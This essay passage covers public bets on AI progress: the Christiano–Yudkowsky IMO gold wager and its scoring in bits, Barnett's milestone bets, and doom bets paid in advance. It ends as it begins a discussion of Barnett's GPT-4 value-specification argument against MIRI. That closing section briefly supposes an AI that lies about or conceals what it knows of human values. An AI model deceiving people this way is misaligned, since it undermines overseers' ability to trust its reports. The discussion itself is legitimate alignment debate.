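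In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" if AI solved theorem-proving problems in 2023 and the Grand Challenge in 2024. Somebody pointed out that Metaculus put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. He had doubled the Metaculus forecast, which seemed to him much too low, and he said he was making no claim about Christiano's view.

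Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach and gave it a 4% chance. He was relying on his memory of the IMO, which he had attended in 2008. He then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive automated theorem prover attempting each one. Gold required only four of the six problems in more years than he remembered. He judged that the prover would probably fail in four of the ten years, that another four would be tough but possible, and that he could imagine it succeeding in the other two. A developer would also get several attempts, one each summer. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and kept the 4% for the harder feat of solving the hardest problem on the paper.

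Christiano published the terms in February 2022, shortly after OpenAI had announced a theorem prover that solved two IMO problems. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the Grand Challenge's time limits, at the IMO of 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. They dropped the Challenge's requirement that the developers release the AI as open source. They staked their reputations rather than money.

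For the 4% claim, Christiano wanted a rule that would identify the hardest problem before anyone had seen the paper. Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 counted instead. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this claim.

Several readers thought gold was a poor measure of what the two men cared about. One, a jury member at a similar competition, said that existing algebra software could probably handle most olympiad geometry once somebody had translated the problems. He thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without any of the ability needed for its last problem. Christiano largely agreed. He was mainly confident that machines would find the hardest, most improvised problems very hard. Among people, the ability to solve those goes along with winning gold, but machines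 might win gold without it, so his probability of gold "had to go way up".

Christiano also pressed Yudkowsky to name a higher probability. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI won gold, and said that in that case Yudkowsky should accept a larger loss if none did. Yudkowsky did not raise his figure, and after emailing him, Christiano treated it as a flat 16%.

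### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Christiano proposed to score the outcome in bits of epistemic credit. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave it twice the probability wins one bit. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get

log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

and if none did, Christiano would get

log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bit

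which he rounded to an eighth. The scores are so unequal because both men expected that no AI would win. They had given that outcome 92% and 84%, which are nearly the same number, so it would have said very little about which of them to believe.

Before the event, neither man could expect to gain much from the bet. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about a twentieth of a bit. If Christiano's 8% was right, he could expect to gain about 0.04 bits. In a bet with one man at 75% and the other at 25%, the kind Yudkowsky had called so hard to find, the winner would have gained 1.58 bits whatever the outcome, and each man would have expected to gain about 0.8. It would have taken sixteen or more olympiad bets to match that expected gain.

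Christiano first wrote that if he and Yudkowsky had started with equal weight, Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight if an AI won gold, and Christiano should get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if none did. He was thinking of an onlooker who averages the forecasts of several experts. Under Bayes' rule, the onlooker treats the experts' weights as odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities the experts gave to the actual outcome. Equal weights therefore become 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favor after a gold, and 1.095:1 in Christiano's favor otherwise.

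A reader checked the arithmetic by supposing that each man started with 1,000 units of play money. At odds of 9 to 1, Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky 37. If there is a gold medal, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, which gives the 2:1 ratio. If there is no gold, Christiano leads by 1,037 to 963, a ratio of 1.08. The reader's odds were slightly off, because the simple average of the two forecasts is 12%, or odds of 22 to 3 against. At those odds Yudkowsky stakes about 45, and the ratio without a gold is 1.095.

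Another commenter thought that doubling anybody's weight was "far too strong", as neither man had spent much effort on the olympiad question. This commenter would have used a factor of about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 after none. The change would have been larger if an AI won in 2022 than if it took until 2025.

An onlooker could get from 2 to 1.05 by giving a probability *p* that the 8% and the 16% really came from the two men's broader theories of AI, and assuming that otherwise both theories would have implied 12%. After a gold, the ratio is (12 + 4*p*) / (12 − 4*p*), which equals 1.05 when *p* is about 7%. If no AI wins, the same *p* gives about 1.007, close to the commenter's other figure. With *p* at 50%, the ratio after a gold would be 1.4. The commenter was rather severe, but the original ratio of 2 requires *p* to be 100%, which is much harder to defend for numbers that took a few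 hours at most to produce.

Christiano accepted most of this. He said that the standard rule for combining experts would give the doubling, but that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. He moved the passage about weights to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other". He kept the bit as the score on this question.

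### What Christiano said he would update

He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his beliefs. He gave a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2040, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and said a gold might raise this to 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. He reasoned that a gold would suggest AI progress depends more on how much engineering effort people choose to make than on slow, steady increases in model scale.

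With these numbers, the odds of transformative AI go from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds of hard takeoff go from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies a ratio of 7/3, or about 2.33.

Conservation of expected evidence then fixes where he should have ended up if no AI had won, which he did not state. He gave gold an 8% chance, so for transformative AI

25% = 8% × 40% + 92% × *x*

and *x* is about 23.7%. The same sum for hard takeoff gives about 28.3%.

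| Claim | Before | After a gold | Implied likelihood ratio | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.33 | 28.3% |

If the four years had passed without a gold, he should have changed his estimate on either question by less than two points. Anyone who then accused him of ignoring the result would have been wrong.

The table also shows that he saw only a weak link between the olympiad result and a hard takeoff. His figures imply that he gave gold a probability of about 13% if there was going to be a hard takeoff and about 6% if there was not, so he expected AI to miss gold in either case.

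The ratio of 2 in the table happens to match the ratio behind Yudkowsky's one bit, but the table compares two hypotheses about the future, both judged by Christiano, while the bit compares two people. Christiano could move from 25% to 40% on transformative AI without trusting Yudkowsky any more, and an onlooker could come to trust Yudkowsky more without changing their mind about 2040.

Christiano was just as explicit about what the bet would not test. He thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would not bear much on deep facts about intelligence. It would not test whether extrapolating trends works, since there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Nor would it test his expectations that progress is smooth in crowded fields and that investors pour money into economically important AI long before it becomes transformative, because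 theorem proving had little economic value and few people had invested in it. The points left untested were the main ones he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about. He described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Christiano added that a bronze or silver medal, to which he gave roughly 20%, would not change his view and would earn Yudkowsky nothing. If an AI won gold in only some of the years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, his update would be in the same direction but "somewhat more limited".

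### The result in July 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal score, though they took longer than the rules allow. They solved problem 6, which very few contestants managed that year, and this nearly counted against the 4% claim. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule selected problem 3, which the systems failed to solve. He had written this exception because he correctly expected machines to find combinatorics harder.

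By June 2025 the bet had a large audience. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had been betting on the outcome since early 2022, and some worried that the terms were ambiguous. Yudkowsky had once said the technical capability would exist "by end of 2025", which might have allowed an AI built that autumn to attempt the July paper. Christiano explained how he would judge the bet in a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July and finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. It could write proofs in ordinary or formal language, and it would get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, but he would accept its own grading if it looked defensible. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025 (2025)* described the comment as thorough. Christiano said he would have given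 the looser end-of-2025 version 10%, which would have cut Yudkowsky's prize to about 0.68 bit.

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July. According to the company's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, an experimental language model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of the 42 points. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

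On Monday, Google DeepMind announced the same score in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), this time with grading by the IMO's own coordinators. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, collected the statements, including one in which the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that 35 points was a gold-medal score. Both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6.

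The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into such announcements. He wrote that a team of students who might not reliably reach bronze could reach gold if their leader gave them several days, rewrote the questions or submitted only the best of many answers. He declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand. His worry applies more to OpenAI, which chose its own graders, than to Google, whose result alone was enough to settle the bet. Christiano also helped by ruling on most of these points in advance, when he didn't know whom his rulings would favor.

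Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. Yudkowsky had won his bit.

Problem 6 in 2025 was a combinatorics problem, so it counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and no AI solved it. The outcome he had given a 4% chance therefore did not happen at any of the four olympiads. That gained him nothing against Yudkowsky, who had never given a probability for it. In 2021 Christiano had suggested a side bet. He thought that an AI good enough for gold had only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%. If Yudkowsky had agreed to 50%, Christiano would have gained log₂(80/50), or about 0.68 bit, from the failure on problem 6, and the two would have finished about a third of a bit apart.

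Mowshowitz called the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut", because Christiano had largely been doubting that an AI would solve the hardest problem. That describes Christiano's reasoning fairly, but he had separately given an 8% chance to gold, and an AI won gold. The AI's failure on problem 6 does affect how much he should change his estimates. In 2022 he had promised less than the full jumps to 40% and 50% if an AI won gold in only one of the years without solving the hardest problem. He never said how much less.

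Even those smaller jumps should not all have come in July 2025. Traders on Manifold had at one point put the chance of gold above 80%, and on 12 July, a few days before the contest, they put it at 45%. Someone who still held Christiano's 2022 figures and agreed with the traders that day should already have put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at about 31% (45% of 40% plus 55% of 23.7%). Most people who changed their minds about AI in those years did so gradually and for many reasons, so nobody could have told by watching them how much the olympiad contributed.

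Christiano made most of his comments on updating before the result. In the June comment he wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. He thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard tasks are in a field one knows well, and that he had kept his final number too low because he wanted to stay consistent with his first answer. He also mentioned adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the forecast that he most disagreed with.

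He had also been wrong about the method. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. Instead, general language models reached gold with proofs written in prose, in a year when the threshold was 35.

When a trader on Manifold asked whether he would rule on the market, Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would probably work out between them how the debate had settled and "hopefully write that up". Neither appears to have published new probabilities for 2040 or for hard takeoff in response to the medal.

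### How much the medal revealed

Three weeks after the contest, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, argued that the achievement was little evidence about the progress of AI. The argument was mostly about which problems happened to be set that year. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale on which 50 is "brutal". An exam usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 Chen rated the first five at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Since 2000, only one earlier exam had five problems rated 25 or less, and only two other problems had been rated 50.

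AI systems could already do most of what the first five problems demanded. In May, Google had reported that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and the systems that won silver in 2024 had solved one rated 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when evaluators gave it four attempts. So the five successes were at a familiar level, and the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. A more typical exam, with a second hard problem rated around 40, could have shown whether the new models had caught up with the earlier specialised system.

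Epoch AI also read the proofs. The key step in problem 1 is noticing that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle. A person can then reduce the problem to its smallest case in a sentence, while the models took paragraphs of algebra to do the same. On problem 3, the obvious approach worked for the models, as it does for human contestants. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability because, with one submission per problem, they wrote five long proofs that had no logical gaps and were in a form that no computer can check automatically.

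This argument is persuasive about how much July 2025 added to what people knew in June. Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because the bet compared forecasts from 2021 and 2022, and everything that had happened since then counts. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, recalled forecasting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. In one running public forecast, the median date for IMO gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024.

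By the same logarithmic measure, an event that Christiano gave an 8% chance carried log₂(1/0.08), or about 3.6 bits of surprise for him. The figure was 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky, at 16%, and about 1.2 bits for the traders, who were at 45% on 12 July. Before the contest began, anyone who trusted the market could therefore have learned well over half of what Christiano had to learn about AI and olympiad mathematics.

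But Epoch AI's point about luck weakens the bet as a comparison of theories. Christiano had expected that if a gold came, it would come in a year whose problems happened to suit machines. The 2025 exam was unusually favorable in one respect, because it had one very hard problem rather than two moderately hard ones. That difference had nothing to do with takeoff, and it could easily have decided who won.

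### What one bit can settle

Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, so he thought it unlikely, and Christiano thought it slightly less likely still. The result is evidence that Christiano was too confident on this question. He had said beforehand that such a result would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and would suggest that his own error bars were too narrow. It favors Yudkowsky on the need for modesty in forecasting, but does not show that he foresaw how AI would develop.

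Other people made better forecasts than either of them. One reader of the 2022 post gave 30% and, when asked why, said it was "just an intuition" that the problem would be easier than most people thought. By the scoring rule, that reader beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bit, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano, so a one-bit lead is not enough to make Yudkowsky an authority on AI. In the first weeks of the Manifold market, another reader sold the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still far above both men's forecasts. A commenter had warned Christiano that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have liked Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

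The credit is also easy to lose. A forecaster who doubles someone else's 8% gains one bit when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, so eight failures cancel a success. Doubling improves the score in the long run if such events happen more than about 11.6% of the time. Finding out whether Yudkowsky's doublings succeed more often than that would take dozens of them, made in advance on questions he had not picked for being the other side's weakest, but there was only one. Other people bet money on the same olympiad, and a forecasting tournament included a question about it, but those forecasts cannot add to Christiano's or Yudkowsky's record.

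Christiano wrote in 2022 that updates of this size are "slow going" and that a larger portfolio of bets would have been better. An onlooker who trusted both men equally at first, and counted each result at the full factor of 2, would need to see Yudkowsky win seven bets like this one in a row to favor him by 100 to 1. An onlooker who at first trusted Christiano nine times as much as Yudkowsky would still trust him four and a half times as much after he lost this bet. With the commenter's factor of 1.05, the ratio would fall only from 9 to about 8.6.

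The bet is more useful for checking whether a person responds to evidence. Christiano had published his starting credences, the evidence that would change them and roughly how much it would change them. That is everything an accuser needs, and accusers rarely have it. Christiano conceded when he lost. Anyone can check whether he followed through by asking for his current figures and comparing them with the 40% and 50%, allowing for the failure on problem 6 and all the other evidence since 2022. Yudkowsky published no such list. He never said how much less likely a hard takeoff would have seemed to him if the machines had failed in all four years. He had put the chance of their failing at 84%, so it might well have barely changed his estimate.

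## Money bets on short timelines and on extinction

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their reputations, but other people in these disputes have bet money, usually a few hundred dollars and occasionally much more. The rationale is that anyone who makes a radical claim about AI should bet money on it, and that a person who won't may not believe it.

### The 2022 bet on seven milestones

In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. Expecting dangerous AI this soon is called having short timelines. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called the writer's claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They bet that at most one of seven listed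 events would happen by the deadline. Takers could choose even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or odds of 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

Barnett later went back over the list and found fault with almost all of it.

| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing earns 25%, and scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
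| A company trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | Computing was doubling every six months, which would be fast enough |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| AI solves over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| AI wins IMO gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
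| A robot washes and puts away dishes reliably, at close to human speed | Still probably a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had meant |

The odds did not fit the claim very well. Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 version, put up $1,500 against $500, which makes sense only for someone who thinks at least two of the events are more than 75% likely to happen. One reader objected that a person could agree with the original 30% and still decline. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give the events much more. That is true, but the higher figure may still be below 75%. Someone might give dangerous AI by 2030 a 30% chance, be sure that at least two of the events would come with it, and otherwise put the chance of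 two events at 50%. That person's overall estimate would be 65%, and they should refuse the bet.

Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He took it because, at those odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Readers who took the offer as a sign that he expected little progress by 2030 misread it.

The person whose post started the argument retracted it and said they would take the 2026 version. Barnett and Besiroglu eventually bet with two other people: Tomás B., who staked $500 at even odds on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger.

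### How Barnett lost, and how far he moved

Within a few months, a Google model called Minerva scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett cut his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the probabilities at which he expected to break even on the two bets. But he said his median date for AGI had moved earlier by only a few years. He had downloaded the dataset and found many of the problems very simple. He had also learned that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy and that language models had not turned out to be surprisingly good at mathematics.

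This sounds like explaining the evidence away, and one of his opponents had a good reply. If existing models could do much better on MATH than anyone had noticed, then Barnett had been underrating them, which should shorten his timelines too. The opponent offered a second bet, replacing MATH with something harder. Barnett declined, saying that his mistake had come from carelessness and that he did not want to research a replacement.

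By December he had accepted much of this. Barnett (2022) wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that using ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could reason over long sequences more easily than he had believed. He attributed his change of mind more to his own earlier ignorance than to any new ability in the model. He also gave other reasons: a forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037, he had underestimated how fast companies might increase spending on training, and he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by three to ten years instead of twenty. His new median was about 2047.

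Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett had not yet lost, but he thought any win would be on a technicality. One of the winners took the money and reserved the right to give it back if the world turned out unexpectedly well. About three years after the bet, a reader noted that AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions but neither of the two about robots and cars.

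Another reader thought Barnett still hadn't changed his view enough. The reader argued that the bet was meant to test the view that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, so Barnett should accept that view now that he had lost. Barnett answered that "AGI" could mean two different things. His median date for an AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for an AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

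Barnett has the stronger case here. He said he never had a very high credence that he would win, so suppose he gave himself a 55% chance on the 2026 bet. He then had a 45% chance of losing, and by conservation of expected evidence, a loss could multiply his credence in anything by at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2. If he had put 10% on the three-to-seven-year view, losing the bet could have raised that to 22% at most. He needed other evidence to go further. He had some by 2023, and he moved his median by more than twenty years.

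The bet helped because it named particular datasets, and the money seems to have mattered little. When models began to solve one of the datasets, Barnett looked at the problems in it. He was "quite shocked" at how poor his reasoning had been on nearly every item, and surprised that more people hadn't bet against him. A reader wondered whether the people with short timelines didn't really believe in them. Barnett thought it more likely that few of them had examined the benchmarks either.

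### Turning a win into somebody else's update

After GPT-4's release, the LessWrong user azsantosk announced a bet with Michael Vassar in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The conditions followed a Metaculus question, except that the AI did not have to be open source. Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute over the result. AI systems achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, so azsantosk won on any ordinary reading of the conditions.

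Vassar had asked azsantosk by email how winning a bet like this could get other people to update. azsantosk thought that many people had not considered the question enough to have a view. Their belief was in what he called a "superposition state", and they could settle on any view afterwards without feeling surprised. He wanted them to commit to a view beforehand so that they would notice when they were wrong.

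Some of his readers did commit themselves, though not in the way he hoped. One agreed that AI would probably soon solve mathematics but thought this would show no great gain in capability, because software can check proofs, so an AI can learn by practising against itself. Another agreed, but expected the successful systems to be incompetent at most real-world tasks, as AlphaGo's successors are. Neither had reason to be surprised by the medal itself, but both had reason to be surprised that the winners were general language models writing in prose. If azsantosk wants to change their minds, he should point to that rather than to the $500.

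He also wrote that if AI did not come close, he would think superintelligence was further away and suspect that progress depended more on better search algorithms than on larger models. A reader asked why, since to them failure would suggest that models needed to be bigger. These two interpretations point toward opposite policies on computing power, and it was useful to discuss the disagreement openly before anyone knew how the bet would turn out.

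### Paying the pessimist first

None of these bets was about extinction. A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction cannot collect, so in January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that the pessimist would be paid first (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth then. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world in the way they intended. The debt passes to heirs on both sides.

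The probability of doom that makes these terms attractive depends on how the pessimist values money in 2030. Let *p* be the pessimist's probability that the world ends in time, and *r* the yearly rate, after inflation, at which they discount a payment thirteen years away. A pessimist who means to pay gains if

100 > (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³

or, rearranged,

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

The optimist has the same sum to do from the other side, but must also allow for a chance *d* that the world survives and the pessimist doesn't pay. The optimist gains if their own probability of doom is below

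1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / (2 × (1 − *d*))

With a 10% chance of non-payment, the thresholds are as follows.

| Yearly discount rate | Pessimist gains if doom is above | Optimist gains if doom is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 44% |
| 2% | 35% | 28% |
| 4% | 17% | 7% |
| 5% | 6% | no probability low enough |

At a discount rate of 2%, two people who put the chance of doom at 36% and 27% could both welcome the bet, though they hardly disagree by the standards of this debate. An onlooker also cannot infer a bettor's credence from the bet without knowing the discount rate, because raising the rate from 0% to 5% lowers the pessimist's threshold for accepting from 50% to 6%.

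The problem gets worse if either bettor can use a bank. The economist Scott Sumner objected under Caplan's post that, apart from its publicity value, the bet was an ordinary loan, since the end of the world would cancel a mortgage too. Suppose the pessimist can borrow $100 at a real interest rate *b*. The expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × 100 × (1 + *b*)¹³ on the loan and (1 − *p*) × 200 on the bet. The (1 − *p*) cancels, so the bet is the cheaper way to borrow if *b* is above about 5.5%, and the loan is cheaper otherwise, whatever probability *p* the pessimist assigns to doom.

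The same cancellation applies to Caplan. If he would otherwise have invested the $100, the end of the world would have wiped out that investment too. He said he regarded the wager primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At a real rate of 2%, he comes out ahead if his chance of being paid, if the world survives, is better than about 65%. He could have accepted the same terms even if he had secretly thought doom 90% likely, as long as he had no plans to spend the $100 sooner.

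Yudkowsky also said the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part", though he allowed that people might infer something from the fact that survival to 2030 was the most he had felt able to ask for. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had won all of his. It amused him to try to use Caplan's luck to save the world. If Yudkowsky pays in 2030, anyone who presents the payment as a refutation of his views on AI will be claiming more than either party did at the time of the bet.

 

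A commenter called entirelyuseless described an older and far more revealing bet. In 2008 the commenter paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below 1%. Even thirty years of interest at 5% would raise that limit to only about 4%. Because the bet has no deadline, it tests what he thinks such a machine would do, not when it might arrive.

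### Larger stakes and the trouble with collecting

A commenter under Caplan's post, Silas Barta, mocked people who signal their sincerity about the weightiest matters by betting trivial sums. Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to be fatal, has bet much more. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) described giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, so he ignored it and worried about being paid. Stocks returning 5% a year would have grown by a factor of 1.2 over the period, so to match that he needed to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe him.

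Doubling in 3.67 years is a real interest rate of about 21%. Readers told Colbourn that he could borrow at a lower rate. He had no stable income and could not get a bank loan, but he could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, so he would have owed about €14,200 on €10,000 over the same period. By the argument above, his probability of doom makes no difference to that comparison. He replied that the rate might rise and that he could lose his collateral. He also said his main motive was to show how serious he was. One critic thought this slightly harmful, because people who accept bad terms for publicity make bets a poorer guide to what people believe.

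Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 but had trouble guaranteeing payment. He had been told that a contract using his house as security would probably not hold up. Escrow would tie up the money, and a pessimist who has to set aside €20,000 to receive €10,000 up front would have more to spend before the end without the bet. So the pessimist has a reason to bet only if the optimist trusts them to pay.

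*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reported a new wager with Colbourn, $250 now against $500 in 2030, and said nobody else had tried to make the same bet with Caplan since Yudkowsky. Caplan added that if doomers took their view seriously, they would be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. This argument has some force against a person who is sure of doom by a particular date, but much less against someone who is 90% sure of doom eventually and gives it a 20% chance before the loan is due, because that person will probably have to repay. Colbourn answered that he put doom at maybe 60% and that burning the commons for short-term gain was how the world had got into this mess.

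He had also wanted to bet against someone who dismissed the danger and was hostile to people like him, but his opponent was an effective altruist who had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. Bettors choose one another, and the people whose beliefs are in dispute often don't bet. Ted Sanders suggested that Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets, which would also produce a perfect record.

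### Writing terms that hold

A badly chosen rule can cause a bet to be decided by something other than its subject. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records the trades in a real-money market on IMO gold, with about $1 million in volume. The market's rule named two outside competitions as the sources for its result. In the last recorded trades, a "yes" share, worth a dollar if AI won, cost a tenth of a cent, although two companies' models had reached gold-medal scores that July. Presumably neither competition had awarded its prize to an AI. A human judge like Mowshowitz can avoid this, but has to be trusted. Caplan's $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who thinks AI may transform the world economy, depends entirely on trust because Caplan himself is the judge. As *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains, the bet runs to the end of 2044.

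*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has the most careful terms so far. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The terms specify the official data series and which estimate decides a close result, exclude a rebound from a recession, and count only humans as people. There is no escrow, and the parties will choose an arbiter only if they need one.

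The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but that isn't either side's credence. If money would be worth half as much to them in a world that rich, people betting on explosive growth need to think its probability is above one in three for the bet to be worthwhile. And if AI kills everyone in 2031 without first making them rich, nobody collects. At best, odds put a limit on what each side believes. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives both bettors' credences alongside the terms, $5,000 against $25,000. The odds implied about a 17% chance of a crash, while one bettor thought it roughly 25% likely and the other about 4%. Readers learned much more from these credences, which the bettors could publish at no cost, than from the stakes.

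Bets still require people to choose a number, a date and a rule, which essays about AI seldom do, and they leave a debt that others can ask about. Barnett had always thought that AI could do well on benchmarks long before it changed the economy. If he had only written an essay saying so, he could have let 2023 pass without comment. Because he had bet, the top of his post lists the dates when he grew doubtful and then conceded, and the date when Besiroglu conceded.

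He worried that people would use the bet to say he had been deeply wrong, and that his credibility would "blow up". A reader told him that making the bet was virtuous and that few people had been willing to take it. Those who count such losses against a person should also ask what people who never bet were predicting at the time, because otherwise they reward vagueness.

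## Did GPT-4 refute what MIRI had said about human values?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, generally did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. That October, seven months after conceding his own bets on AI milestones, Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that because of GPT-4, MIRI's Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should think alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people want) was easier than they used to believe. All three replied that he had misread them.

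None of them had bet on the question or published a probability for it. To decide whether MIRI had ignored evidence, people had to work out from old essays and talks what its researchers used to believe.

### Barnett's argument

People were already making a cruder accusation, that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values, that GPT-4 plainly does understand them, and that MIRI was therefore wrong. MIRI usually answered that a superintelligence would of course understand people, and that the difficulty was getting it to care. Barnett agreed with MIRI about this, and later added a note at the top of his post asking readers not to mistake his argument for the cruder one.

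Barnett's own argument was about a task that lies between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. The task is to produce a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, roughly as a person would judge it. MIRI's writers had called this value identification or value specification. Programmers with such a function could then try to build a machine that maximises it. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't give them this function, because it might lie about what it knows or say nothing.

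1. MIRI never said that advanced AI would fail to understand human values.
2. MIRI did say that it would be hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes about as people would, and also hard to make an AI care about maximising it.
3. GPT-4 is close to being such a function. Anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome is good, and its answers are about as reasonable as an ordinary person's.
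4. One of the two hard tasks has therefore turned out easier than MIRI expected, so MIRI should think alignment as a whole somewhat easier.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone had solved the problem of making an AI care. He also thought that GPT-4 did more than answer questions well, since it usually did what a user meant by an instruction rather than following it with perverse literalness. He expected models that could handle images as well as text to do better still, and offered to bet on this.

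A critic could dispute step 3 by saying that the function must be far better than an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett thought this contradicted the standard MIRI had set. Yudkowsky had written that when he called alignment lethally difficult, he meant that people do not know how to build a very powerful AI that can be trusted not to kill everyone. He said he was not talking about perfection, or about machines that settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

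### The passages he relied on

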